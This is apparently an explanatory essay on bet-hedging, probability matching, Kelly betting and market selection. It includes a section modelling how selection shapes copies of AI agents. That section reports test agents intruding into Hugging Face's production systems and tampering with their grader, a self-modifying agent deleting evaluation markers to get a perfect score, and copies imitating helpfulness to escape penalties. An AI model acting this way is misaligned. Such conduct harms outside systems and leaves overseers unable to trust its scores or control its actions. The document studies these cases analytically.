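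Gamblers call this result the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. A bettor who must stake everything on each race, and who wants wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run, divides the money between the horses in proportion to their chances of winning. The payouts do not affect this split, only the constant in the growth formula. In Rivoire and Leibler's race, where both horses are equally likely to win, the best split is half and half even though one pays six times as much as the other.

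Brennan and Lo repeat the economist Paul Samuelson's objection that maximizing the growth rate suits only investors with one attitude to risk, in which each doubling of wealth is worth the same. The objection doesn't apply to lineages, because the one with the highest growth rate ends up as nearly the whole population without needing any attitude to risk.

### When members do not share the risk

Now suppose each individual faces its own conditions, which favour a with probability 80% independently of everybody else's. The good and bad draws average out within every generation, and a large lineage multiplies by

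m(0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)) = m(0.2 + 0.6f).

This is highest at f = 1. A lineage that always chooses a multiplies by 0.8m per generation and a matching lineage by 0.68m, so after 50 generations the matching lineage is about 3,400 times smaller. The only change from the shared gamble is that relatives no longer all win or lose at the same time; each individual's odds and payoffs are the same.

When risk is only partly shared, whether noise survives depends on how the shared and individual risks are combined, as well as on their proportions. If members share the same conditions in half of the generations and face separate ones in the other half, the growth rate is the average of the two logarithms, and the best f is 0.88. Brennan and Lo instead make each member's number of offspring a weighted sum of a common and an individual component. With equal weights, the best f is 1, because the individual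 component guarantees that some members reproduce even in a bad generation. Random choice then raises the growth rate only if the common component has more than about 79% of the weight.

The payoffs also matter. Let a wrong choice produce c times as many offspring as a right one. The best share is then

f = (0.8 − 0.2c)/(1 − c),

which rises from 80% at c = 0 to 87% at c = 0.1 and reaches 100% at c = 0.25. If a mistake leaves an individual with even a quarter of the offspring of a success, the lineage that never hedges wins.

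Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) tested this dependence on payoffs in *To maximize or randomize*. Their 82 volunteers guessed 200 times which of two film stars' pictures a computer would show, when one picture appeared 70% of the time. A right guess earned two virtual dollars, while a wrong guess earned nothing for some volunteers and one dollar for others. In the lineage model, the best share of guesses for the likelier picture is 70% under the first payoffs and 100% under the second. Anyone who wants to earn the most should always guess the likelier picture under both.

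Volunteers who got nothing for a wrong guess randomized more. The softmax rule with a fixed temperature predicts the reverse, because the likelier picture was worth 0.8 dollars more per guess than the other when a wrong guess earned nothing, and only 0.4 more under the other payoffs. But each player's luck in the game was independent of the others', so the evolutionary explanation requires people to carry over habits that their ancestors acquired under shared risks. Volunteers who thought they had found a pattern, when there was none, also randomized more. Perhaps people look harder for patterns when a wrong guess earns nothing.

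### Small lineages

The growth formula assumes a lineage large enough for the 80/20 split to hold in every generation. In smaller lineages, noise raises the risk of dying out in the next generation only for a lone founder. A single matching individual fails 32% of the time, compared with 20% for one that always chooses a. A matching lineage dies out 16% of the time with two members and 2% with ten, while the maximizing lineage stays at 20% whatever its size.

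Kuhle (2015), in *Darwinian Adverse Selection*, compares maximizers to passengers who all board the better-maintained of two ferries. If it sinks, they all drown, while less careful travellers are spread over both boats. Kuhle proves that every type that mixes its choices, in whatever proportion, survives forever with probability one, but the proof relies on an infinite number of agents. Nobody reproduces in the model, so m is 1. In the 80/20 example, even a matching group then typically shrinks by 39% per period, which would reduce a million agents to about one after 28 periods. Hedging prolongs survival, but permanent survival requires reproduction, and a matching lineage in this example needs m above 1.65 to grow.

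### Hedging without random individuals

The lineage needs its members to split between the two actions, which they can do by each flipping a coin. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) shows that differences in temperament can also produce the split. Suppose each member can have one offspring for certain, or take a shared gamble that gives four or a quarter with equal probability. If everybody plays safe, the population stays the same size. If everybody gambles, it also stays the same in the long run, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. If half do each, it multiplies by 2.5 in good generations and 0.625 in bad ones, for long-run growth of 25% per generation.

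A population with the right range of attitudes to risk produces the best split for any such gamble, even though each member follows its own preferences without randomizing. The range must run from members who are neutral about risk to members who value a gamble at the harmonic mean of its outcomes (0.47 offspring in this example, compared with an ordinary average of 2.125). Each parent's children must also span the whole range. If children inherited their parent's exact attitude to risk, the cautious and the daring would form two separate lineages, and neither would grow.

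An observer who knew the temperament of each member of Heller and Nehama's population could predict every choice, but could not predict a matching individual's choice with certainty, even knowing everything about its inherited tendencies.

### No single temperature matches everywhere

The softmax rule can produce matching, but only if its temperature suits the environment. Let a right choice be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so that the expected payoffs are p for the likelier action and 1 − p for the other. Softmax then gives odds of exp((2p − 1)/α), while matching requires odds of p/(1 − p). They agree only if

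α = (2p − 1) / ln[p/(1 − p)].

The best temperature is 0.43 at p = 0.8, 0.49 at p = 0.6 and 0.31 at p = 0.95. A lineage with a temperature of 0.43 would lose almost no growth at p = 0.6, because it would choose the likelier action 61% of the time, close to the ideal 60%. At p = 0.95 it would choose the likelier action only 89% of the time and lose 0.023 nats of growth per generation. A rival that started in equal numbers and chose that action 95% of the time would outnumber it by ten to one after a hundred generations.

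The mismatch comes from the choice of payoff. If an agent instead values each action at the logarithm of the probability that the action is right, softmax with a temperature of 1 gives exp(ln p) = p, so the agent matches probabilities in every environment. An entropy bonus fits the shared gamble exactly if the agent's values are log probabilities, but only roughly if they are average payoffs.

### What a nat of information is worth

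Before choosing, suppose all members of the lineage see the same cue, such as a change in the weather. After each reading of the cue they face the original problem with updated probabilities, and the best response is to match those. With E for the conditions and S for the cue, the entropy that reduces their growth falls from H(E) to H(E|S). The growth they gain is

H(E) − H(E|S) = I(S;E),

the mutual information between the cue and the conditions. Every nat of information adds one nat of growth.

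For example, take a cue that is right 90% of the time under either condition. When it points to a, the chance that conditions favour a rises from 80% to 97%, and when it points to b, that chance falls to 31%. The members still hedge in both cases, but less on average. The cue provides 0.248 nats of information about the conditions. With three offspring per success, this raises the growth factor from 1.82 to 2.33.

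Separate cues increase growth even more. If each member has its own cue, also right 90% of the time but with errors independent of everyone else's, the best policy is for every member to follow its cue without randomizing. Nine tenths of the lineage are then right in every generation, and the growth factor is 2.70. The cues raise the log growth rate by 0.395 nats, although each member's cue provides only 0.248 nats of information. Independent errors in perception provide the variety that random choice would otherwise provide, so the lineage is hedged even though every member does what its evidence favours.

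With a shared cue, each nat of information adds one nat of growth. If attention reduces the number of offspring enough to lower growth by c nats per nat of information, the net gain is (1 − c) times the information. Selection therefore favours as much attention as possible when c is below 1 and none when it is above. In the 80/20 example, certainty about the conditions adds 0.500 nats of growth, which would offset the loss of up to 39% of all offspring. The one-for-one rate is exact only when mistakes are fatal. If a wrong choice yields half as many offspring as a right one, certainty adds 0.139 nats.

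Brennan and Lo add intelligence to the case of separate risks, defining it as any positive correlation between an individual's choices and its reproductive success. If intelligence had no drawback, perfect correlation would come to dominate the population. With a drawback, selection can favour imperfect correlation, which is how they explain bounded rationality, or it can favour always choosing the action that is better on average. When the drawback also depends on other features of the environment, groups with different levels of intelligence can grow equally fast and coexist.

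With separate risks in the 80/20 example, a lineage that always knows the right action outgrows one that always chooses a if acquiring the knowledge reduces its offspring by less than 20%. This limit is half as high as under shared risk, because ignorance reduces growth less when the members' luck averages out. The informed individuals choose a 80% of the time, as often as it is right. An observer who can't see the conditions can't distinguish them from individuals that match blindly, since both have an entropy of 0.500 nats per choice. Seeing the conditions would let the observer predict the informed individuals perfectly, but wouldn't make the blind ones any more predictable.

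### Seeds and dormant cells

Biologists call this kind of strategy bet-hedging. Desert annuals are a standard example, because some of their seeds germinate after rain while others stay dormant for another year. Suppose half of all years are wet. A seed that germinates leaves ten seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, while a dormant seed has a 90% chance of surviving the year. Germinating therefore yields five seeds on average, and dormancy yields 0.9. Yet a plant whose seeds all germinate loses its whole lineage in the first dry year. The long-run growth rate is highest when 45% of the seeds germinate each year, which multiplies the lineage by 1.57 a year. As the yield in wet years rises, the best share to germinate approaches 50%, the probability of a wet year.

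Bacterial persistence needs far less noise. In many bacterial populations, a few cells go dormant and survive antibiotics that kill the growing cells. Suppose growing cells double every generation, dormant cells survive without dividing, and an antibiotic kills all growing cells in one generation out of a thousand. If each cell's state is drawn independently every generation, the best share of dormant cells is 0.2%. The population then grows only about 1% more slowly than one that never meets an antibiotic, while a population without dormant cells would die at the first dose. An observer who bets that any given cell is growing is right 99.8% of the time. The entropy is 0.014 nats per cell, compared with 0.500 for the 80/20 matcher, so selection can favor random choice while individuals remain easy to predict.

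These rates are calculated from the assumed conditions, not measured. *Stochasticity enhances the gaining of bet-hedging strategies in contact-process-like dynamics* (Hidalgo, Pigolotti and Muñoz, 2018) cites field and laboratory confirmations of bet-hedging in bacteria, viruses, insects and plants, and uses a model to study when it helps most. In the model, individuals choose between a safe way of reproducing and a risky one that is better on average but fluctuates for everyone at once. With one set of values, a population that uses only the safe way or only the risky way shrinks at a rate of 0.06. If each individual picks between them at random with equal probability, the population grows at a rate of 0.065.

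In this model, the gain from mixing rises in proportion to the variance of the conditions. Hidalgo and colleagues also found larger benefits when individuals could place offspring only on neighbouring sites, especially when those sites formed a line. Chance births and deaths matter more in these populations than in a well-mixed one. This demographic noise can make hedging more valuable in an established population, although a lone founder can do worse by hedging, as shown above.

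### Noise in copying

So far offspring have inherited f exactly. Copying errors affect selection in another way, which Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and colleagues studied in 2001 with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time. According to Caltech, they bred 40 pairs from 40 ancestors and exposed one member of each pair to four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the organism from the low-mutation environment came to copy itself at least about 1.5 times as fast as its partner. The researchers then made the partners in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the faster organism won at low rates and the slower one at high rates.

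The slower organisms won by survival of the flattest, in which a low, broad fitness peak beats a tall, narrow one. Suppose one type makes 1.5 copies for every copy that another makes, but 80% of its mutations are fatal, compared with 40% for the slower type. If mutations fall at random, with an average of U per copy, the share of copies without a fatal mutation is exp(−0.8U) for the fast type and exp(−0.4U) for the slow one. The fast type leads while 1.5 exp(−0.8U) exceeds exp(−0.4U), which holds up to U = 1.01. Above that, the slow type leaves more working copies. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) derives the same reversal for traits that vary continuously, and adds that a population on a very high peak can go extinct if the slopes are steep and the mutations large enough.

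*Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005) reran the contests and confirmed the reversal, although one of the 12 pairs showed no clear pattern. In the original experiment, the winner changed at 0.88 to 3.66 mutations per copy, with a mean of 1.39. When Comas and colleagues drew the organisms' starting priorities at random for every contest, the mean rose to 2.05. The viruses in their comparison have 0.03 to 1.07 mutations per copy, so Comas and colleagues doubt that the result extends to natural viral populations. The viral experiments recounted in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* were done in the laboratory with bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

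Types on steep fitness peaks can outcompete types on broad, flat ones even when mutation is frequent. In *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, simulated replicators on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in every pairing but one. In that pairing, the steep type could barely maintain itself at the mutation rate used.

The researchers set the mutation rate in all of these experiments, so the results show selection favouring types that tolerate copying noise rather than the noise itself. Wilke and Adami (2003) note that a population can raise its average fitness this way while its individuals copy themselves more slowly.

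### Free fitness

Breadth also matters when mutations are rare, if the population is small. Chance then plays a large part in which mutants spread, and a slightly worse type sometimes replaces a better one. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that the long-run outcome has the same mathematical form as a physical system at a fixed temperature. In the version that *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) gives, a population spends a share of its time at genotype i proportional to

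exp(2NFᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the logarithm of the genotype's fitness and N the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation. This is the softmax rule with a temperature of 1/(2N). Its probabilities maximize

average F + H/(2N),

where H is the entropy of the distribution over genotypes. The biologist Yoh Iwasa had earlier named this quantity free fitness, by analogy with free energy in physics. It is the objective of an agent with an entropy bonus, even though no organism in the population chooses anything at random.

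Suppose one genotype has an F of 0.01, a thousand others have an F of 0, and mutation favours none of them. The thousand have a combined weight of 1,000, and the best genotype has a weight of exp(0.02N). At N = 100 the population spends less than 1% of its time at the best genotype. At N = 345 it spends half its time there, and at N = 1,000 nearly all of it. Breadth here means the number of equally good genotypes, whereas in the digital organisms it meant the chance that a mutated copy still works.

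If mutation favours some genotypes over others, the entropy term becomes a KL penalty for departing from the distribution that mutation alone would produce. *Evolution of molecular phenotypes under stabilizing selection* (2013) reports that free fitness in this form never falls on the way to equilibrium, as long as each genotype's fitness stays fixed. Average fitness can fall when a population starts at the best genotype and drifts away from it. The result for free fitness does not cover a lineage facing changing conditions, because the fitness of a and b then depends on the generation.

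Population size is also an incomplete measure of the temperature. *Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life* (2021) argues that the environment adds randomness too, and that stress can raise mutation rates. A large population under harsh conditions may therefore evolve as erratically as a much smaller one in a stable environment.

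## Copies of an AI agent kept or discarded by results

A company can run thousands of copies of one AI model, and a change in what the company rewards affects all of them at once. The copies can therefore face a shared gamble, as a lineage of organisms can. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out how selection then shapes an agent that must choose between finishing a task and observing a rule.

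In their example, somebody asks an assistant to share a document. Sending it finishes the task, and withholding it follows a rule of conduct. In each generation, all copies face the same situation, and the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Only copies that took the rewarded action reproduce, as in Brennan and Lo's model, so the fastest-growing lineage again matches the environment, finishing the task as often as finishing is rewarded. The agent can see which situation it is in, so it can match separately in each one. The growth lost by choosing the actions in the wrong proportions is now an average over situations.

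### What counts as reproduction

In this model, a copy reproduces when its own action leads someone to keep or multiply it. A training loop may run many instances of an AI model, keep those that earned a reward for the next round and drop the rest. After release, a customer may give the next job to the instance that completed the last one, and a platform may cut off an instance that broke a rule. Brennan and colleagues represent all these procedures with one number for each situation, the frequency p with which people reward finishing the task.

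People also build environments that do not reflect their own judgments. In a sandbox, an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task, so p is 1 in every situation, including those where people would never approve of finishing it.

Brennan and colleagues recount an incident during a test of this kind. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks with a single measure of success. For 30% to 40% of the targets, the intended route was closed. About 700 agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though investigators also found cases where agents refused or held back. The incident illustrates the conflict between task and rule, but it is not evidence that selection caused the agents' behaviour, because nobody has established how they acquired it.

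### Three ways to settle the conflict

To compare policies, Brennan and colleagues set up 144 equally likely situations. Each has task stakes, which measure how strongly the task objective favours finishing, and conduct stakes, which measure how strongly the conduct objective favours observing the rule. Both run from 0.25 to 3. People never reward finishing if the conduct stakes are 2 or more, as they are in 60 of the situations. Otherwise, people reward finishing more often the further the task stakes exceed the conduct stakes.

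A task-only policy always finishes the task. In the sandbox it outgrows every other policy, because any copy that holds back leaves no descendants. Among people, its lineage dies out in the first generation in which they reward conduct. In the 144 situations, there is a 61% chance of this in any generation, so the lineage lasts 1.6 generations on average. Adding a second objective does not help if the agent always takes the action with the higher combined score, because all its copies still take the same action in situations where people sometimes reward one action and sometimes the other.

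A fixed softmax policy divides its copies between the actions, using weights that the designer sets in advance. In this environment, the weights that lose the least growth give

ln(odds of finishing) = 2.18 × task stakes − 2.98 × conduct stakes.

At conduct stakes of 2.5, where people never reward finishing, the agent finishes 0.5% of the time when the task stakes are 1 and 29% of the time when they are 3. Once the task stakes exceed 3.4, it breaks the rule more often than not, and at 6 it does so 99.6% of the time. An urgent enough request will therefore make the assistant send almost any document. The designer could set the weight on the task stakes to zero, but then the agent would finish at most half the time, even where people nearly always want it to, and the growth loss would rise from 0.074 to 0.32 nats per generation.

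The learned policy counts n, how often a situation has come up, and k, how often people then rewarded finishing. It finishes with probability

(1 + k)/(2 + n),

which gives even odds before it has any experience and converges to p as experience accumulates. After 20,000 generations, or about 139 encounters with each situation, its growth loss is down to 0.005 nats. The stakes do not appear in the formula, so raising them has no effect on the agent's choices. It learns slowly, though. The best fixed policy loses less growth for about the first 1,260 generations, and in the simulation that Brennan and colleagues examined most closely, it still broke the rule less often than the learned policy in 20 of the 60 forbidden situations after 20,000.

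The learned policy is also a softmax, with a temperature of 1 and the logarithms of the two counts as values. The fixed policy's disadvantage therefore comes from using the same weights in every situation, whatever people reward there. A population can follow the learned policy without any individual learning. If it starts with many lineages, each with its own fixed probability of finishing, and all probabilities are equally common, selection alone changes the population's average probability of finishing exactly as the formula describes.

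### What small networks learn

Brennan and colleagues then trained small neural networks in the same 144 situations. Each network took the two stakes as inputs and gave a probability of finishing the task. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward. Others learned by REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes an action more likely after it earns a reward. Both kinds trained either on only the newest observation or on their whole history (full replay). Each network trained for 20,000 generations with human rewards and then 3,000 in the sandbox. The results are averages over five runs.

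| Learner | Growth loss after human rewards (nats) | Breaks the rule after the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Counting formula | 0.0048 | 13% |
| Predicts the reward, full replay | 0.0011 | 12% |
| Predicts the reward, newest only | 0.13 | over 99% |
| REINFORCE, full replay | 1.1 | about 0% |
| REINFORCE, newest only | 1.3 | 100% |

The last column covers the 60 situations in which people never reward finishing. A loss of 1.1 nats means that a matching lineage typically grows three times as fast each generation. The REINFORCE networks lost so much because they had become nearly deterministic. With full replay, the loss was still rising when the human phase ended.

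Both kinds of network had the same information, since a copy that earns nothing can infer that the other action was the rewarded one. The difference comes from what the training maximizes. Let f be a network's probability of finishing and z the logarithm of its odds. REINFORCE raises the average reward of a single copy, pf + (1 − p)(1 − f), whose slope in z is

(2p − 1) f (1 − f).

If people reward finishing more than half the time, this slope is positive for every f between 0 and 1, so training keeps pushing the network towards certainty. A network that predicts the reward maximizes p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f) instead. The slope of that expression is

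p − f,

which is zero when the network matches. Apart from a constant, the expression is also the long-run growth rate of the lineage. Training copies to predict therefore leads them to the mix that is best for the lineage, while training them for reward leads each one to the action that is best for a single copy. REINFORCE does not penalize variety as such. It removes the less common action because that action earns less on average, and with it go the copies that would have survived when the environment rewarded that action.

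A KL penalty limits this drift but does not in general restore matching. The penalized policy's odds of finishing are the reference policy's odds times exp(difference in reward/α), where α is the temperature. Suppose people prefer finishing to observing the rule in 80% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons scores finishing higher by ln 4, the log odds of 80%. With a uniform reference and a temperature of 1, the policy also finishes 80% of the time. If the reference already finishes 80% of the time, the odds become 4 × 4, and the policy finishes 94% of the time. With a uniform reference and a temperature of 0.1, the odds are 4 to the tenth power, so the policy observes the rule about once in a million choices.

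Replay determined whether the networks kept what they had learned. Within four sandbox encounters per situation, predicting networks without replay were breaking the rule more than 97% of the time. The REINFORCE network with full replay had learned to always follow the rule in the 60 forbidden situations, and it still did after 3,000 generations in the sandbox. However, its obedience did not extend far beyond its training. At task stakes of 6, twice the highest it had encountered, it finished a forbidden task 69% of the time, compared with 9% for the predicting network with full replay.

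### When the right amount of noise is zero

Where people never reward finishing, the best probability of finishing is zero, and any remaining noise only causes violations. Under the counting formula, a copy still breaks the rule with probability 1/(2 + n) after n encounters. The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, and over 139 encounters one copy breaks the rule 4.5 times on average.

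A KL penalty solves this problem only if the reference policy never breaks the rule. Suppose the reference policy breaks it once in a thousand times, and breaking it raises the reward by 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the penalized policy breaks the rule 96% of the time.

A designer who trusts the rule can start the agent with a strong prior, which works like a stock of imaginary past encounters in which people rewarded conduct. The designer can also make the agent 99.9% sure that the rule has no exceptions, a belief that it drops at the first exception, or can forbid the action outright. Brennan and colleagues calculate the consequences over 139 encounters:

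| Starting point | Violations by one copy | No violation, one copy | No violation, 100 copies | 100 copies survive if the rule is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 4.5 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 imaginary encounters | 0.87 | 42% | under 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 imaginary encounters | 0.014 | 98.6% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% sure of no exceptions | 0.001 | 99.9% | 91% | 0.5% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

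In the last column, people actually reward finishing 5% of the time. The operator restores the group to 100 copies after each generation, but the group dies out if no copy takes the rewarded action.

If a single violation ends the whole deployment, for instance because a regulator halts it, only a lineage with the prohibition is certain to survive. But a mistaken prohibition destroys the lineage the first time people reward the forbidden action, which happens after 20 encounters on average in this example. A strong prior against the action does almost as badly, because a group of 100 copies usually contains none that take the action when people reward it, even though an infinitely large lineage would always contain a few.

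Later training in a sandbox can also weaken a learned rule. Under the counting formula, after 1,000 encounters with human rewards, it takes another 1,000 in the sandbox before half the copies break the rule. The first violation comes much sooner, more likely than not within 37 sandbox encounters for a single monitored copy and within 4 for a group of 100.

An agent can also reach zero without a permanent prohibition if some mistakes harm the lineage more than others. Suppose a copy that wrongly withholds a document leaves half as many copies as a successful one, while a copy that wrongly sends it leaves none. Withholding every time is then best for the lineage as long as people reward sending no more than half the time. An agent that estimates how often people reward sending, and does what is best for the lineage given that estimate, never sends the document while the estimate is below 50%,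 but it can change its behaviour if the evidence changes. After 100 encounters with human rewards, it would get through at least 100 encounters in the sandbox without a violation, whereas an agent using the counting formula would probably commit one within 12.

### Helpful copies as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour AI copies that help people at their own expense. Each copy in their model either helps, which uses up a fraction c of its resources, or spends everything on its own replication. Every generation there is a chance q of a failure that hits all copies of a lineage at once, such as a fault in their shared weights or infrastructure. If people restore only the helpful copies, and no copy can recover alone, a lineage in which a share f of the copies helps has a growth rate of

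q ln f + (1 − q) ln(1 − cf),

plus a constant. This is highest at f = q/c, or at full helpfulness if q exceeds c. With a 5% chance of failure and a 10% reduction in resources, the fastest-growing lineage has half its copies helping. A lineage without helpers dies at the first failure, and one consisting only of helpers gives up more growth in normal times than the protection is worth.

This protection requires people to recognize which copies helped. Suppose they restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. In the example, selection favours copies that give no help if s is 74% or less. Even if people never make a mistake, helping disappears once the copies' own capacity to recover reaches 53% of what people provide. Benefiting humanity in general gives helpers no advantage, because rival lineages share any extra support that results.

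Penalties for self-directed copies can favour copies that imitate helpfulness over those that help. In one example from Lo and Zhao, helping lowers growth by 10%, people misjudge one copy in ten, and a self-directed copy can pass as helpful by giving up 15% of its growth. If people cut the growth of copies they judge self-directed by 10%, openly self-directed copies still grow fastest, while a 30% cut makes helpful copies grow fastest. With a 90% cut, imitators grow fastest because people mistakenly penalize some helpful copies but never the imitators. The gains may also fade once people stop controlling which copies replicate. If people then restore copies indiscriminately and helping lowers growth by 5%, the number of helpful copies relative to self-directed ones falls by about 92% in 50 generations.

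### Adapting quickly to the wrong target

In a third model, from Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), agents improve themselves. The population starts out matched to an environment in which one action succeeds 40% of the time, and that rate then rises to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best mix. With selection alone, eliminating 99% of the growth loss takes about 145 generations. It takes 22 if the other individuals learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and passing on the improvement. If they also try out one random improvement per generation before learning, it takes 6.2.

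These times assume the learners are aiming at the right mix. Suppose their evaluator sets the target at 80% instead of 60%. The learners start at 40%, pass the best mix and settle at 80%, where they lose 0.105 nats per generation, compared with 0.081 at the start. Trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Selection can still correct the population through the rare lineage that had the right mix from the beginning, but that lineage needs about 90 generations to become as numerous as the learners. Lo and Zhao mention a real case of a faulty evaluator in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that modify their own code. One descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect invented tool use.

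### How well the analogy fits real deployment

Brennan and colleagues state that matching is best only when all copies face the same reward, copies that took the unrewarded action leave no descendants, and the lineage is very large. A platform-wide rule creates shared risk, but customers who each judge their own copy do not. Suppose people reward finishing 80% of the time, but the reward is common to all copies in only one generation in ten and is set independently for each copy in the rest. The best lineage then finishes 97% of the time, and one that matched by finishing 80% of the time would grow more slowly by 0.103 nats per generation.

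A more basic difference is that an operator who drops a copy can usually start another from the same weights, so the copy's failure need not shrink its lineage. Selection then acts mainly when a company chooses between versions of a model, keeping or withdrawing all the copies of a version together. Variety among the copies does not protect them from withdrawal, because the company withdraws those that followed the rule along with those that broke it.

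Mixing also helps only if copies choose independently. Lo and Zhao show that if all copies of a lineage take the same action in each generation, the lineage's growth rate is a weighted average of the rates for the two pure behaviours, so mixing never beats the better pure behaviour. Copies of a language model may be close to this case. In Foster's matching-pennies experiment, Gemma 4 gave the same answer all forty times to most versions of the prompt.

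The agents studied by Brennan and colleagues also cannot ask for clarification or tamper with the scorer. In the OpenAI incident, investigators found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. Even an agent that matches perfectly reproduces only the selector's judgments, which may not be good. So far, Brennan and colleagues have tested their predictions only in networks with two hidden layers of 32 units each. They propose an experiment on an open-weight language model that would vary the stakes, the order of human and sandbox training, and the use of replay.

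## Traders who survive and traders who vanish

In a market, selection acts on wealth. Traders who do better than their rivals have more to invest in the next round and more influence on prices, even if nobody copies them. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that such competition can stand in for rational calculation in economic theory. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whether they got their results by reasoning or by luck. Milton Friedman made a similar argument in 1953 and applied it to speculators. Those who push prices away from their true values must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose their money to better-informed traders. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, use the term "market selection hypothesis" for the general claim that markets redirect resources towards rational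 decision-makers.

Alchian claimed less than Friedman did. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote Alchian's comparison with a race, in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Maximizing expected profit doesn't guarantee survival. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms decide how much of their earnings to pay out. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it.

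### Why the most accurate investor takes everything

The hypothesis does hold in a complete market, where traders can bet on every possible outcome. Suppose each period is either a boom, with probability 0.7, or a slump. One asset pays 1 in a boom and nothing in a slump, and another does the reverse. Investors reinvest all their wealth every period, and each follows a rule for how much of it to put in the boom asset.

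If total wealth is 1 and there is one unit of each asset, the price of the boom asset is the average share of wealth that investors put into it, weighted by their wealth. In a boom, each investor's wealth is multiplied by the share they put into the boom asset, divided by its price. Everyone pays the same price, so it cancels from the ratio of any two investors' wealth. Suppose one investor puts 60% into the boom asset and 40% into the slump asset, while another puts 50% into each. The ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 in every boom and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 in every slump. Over 100 periods with 70 booms, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.2⁷⁰ × 0.8³⁰, or about 430.

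Write p for the true probabilities and f and g for two investors' budget shares. The logarithm of their wealth ratio grows on average by

D(p‖g) − D(p‖f)

per period, so each investor loses growth just as a lineage with the wrong mix does. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, use this formula to show that the investor whose fixed shares have the lowest divergence from the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth.

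| Share in the boom asset | Growth lost per period (nats) | Typical wealth after 100 periods, relative to the exact investor |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | 0.022 | 12% |
| 60% or 80%, by coin flip | 0.025 | 8% |
| 50% | 0.082 | 0.03% |

The 60% investor vanishes if anyone in the market uses the exact shares, but takes over if the only rival is the 50% investor, as in Alchian's race.

Wealth shares in this market change by Bayes' rule. Each investor corresponds to a hypothesis, the investor's budget shares to the hypothesis's predictions, and the investor's starting share of wealth to its prior probability. Prices therefore move like the forecasts of a single Bayesian.

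A badly chosen temperature can produce the fixed errors in the table. When the values are log probabilities, the right temperature is 1. At a temperature of about 2.1, softmax puts 60% into the boom asset. At 0.5, it puts in 84%, which loses 0.066 nats per period.

### Right on average

The investor who flips a coin between 60% and 80% has the right share on average, but their wealth grows more slowly than if they always invested 70%. In booms, their average log share is the logarithm of 0.693, the geometric mean of 0.6 and 0.8, instead of the logarithm of 0.7. In slumps, the geometric mean of 0.4 and 0.2 is 0.283 instead of 0.3. Their wealth therefore grows as if 69.3% of it went into the boom asset, 28.3% went into the slump asset and the remaining 2.4% were thrown away. The loss arises because the logarithm curves downwards, so having 10 points too little in the asset that pays reduces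 growth more than having 10 points too much increases it.

For small errors, the loss is roughly the variance of the share divided by 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, so halving the errors cuts the loss to a quarter. An investor whose share is off by one percentage point, up or down at random, loses 0.00024 nats per period and takes about 2,900 periods to lose half their relative wealth.

In a lineage, the members' separate choices average out, but a single coin flip affects an investor's whole fortune. An investor who staked everything on one asset every period, picking the boom asset 70% of the time, would have a 0.4% chance of having any money left after ten periods. Splitting the money in fixed proportions protects an investor the way randomness protects a lineage, but doesn't require random choices. The exact investor is also completely predictable to anyone who knows the rule, while the coin-flipper's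 trades leave such an observer with ln 2 nats of uncertainty per period.

### Patience counts as well as accuracy

So far nobody has spent anything. In 2000, Sandroni, in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, extended the analysis to traders who choose how much to save. Among traders who are equally patient, those who predict accurately prosper. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, then proved that in complete markets only beliefs and patience determine who survives. Economists measure patience by a discount factor, the weight a person gives to the next period relative to this one. With constant probabilities and fixed beliefs f, a trader vanishes if any rival has a higher value of

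ln(discount factor) − D(p‖f).

A trader who believes that booms have a probability of 0.6 and has a discount factor above 0.971 will outlast a trader with exact beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95.

Attitudes to risk don't appear in this formula, which is surprising, since a cautious trader and a bold one with the same beliefs hold very different portfolios. Blume and Easley explain this by looking at the whole infinite future. Suppose the true probability of a boom is 0.7, but one trader is certain it is 0.6. That trader is also certain that booms will make up 60% of periods in the long run, so they place no value on wealth in a future where booms make up 70%. They sell all their claims on such a future to get more wealth in futures that will never happen. The accurate trader takes the other side of these trades and eventually owns everything.

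### When learning is too slow

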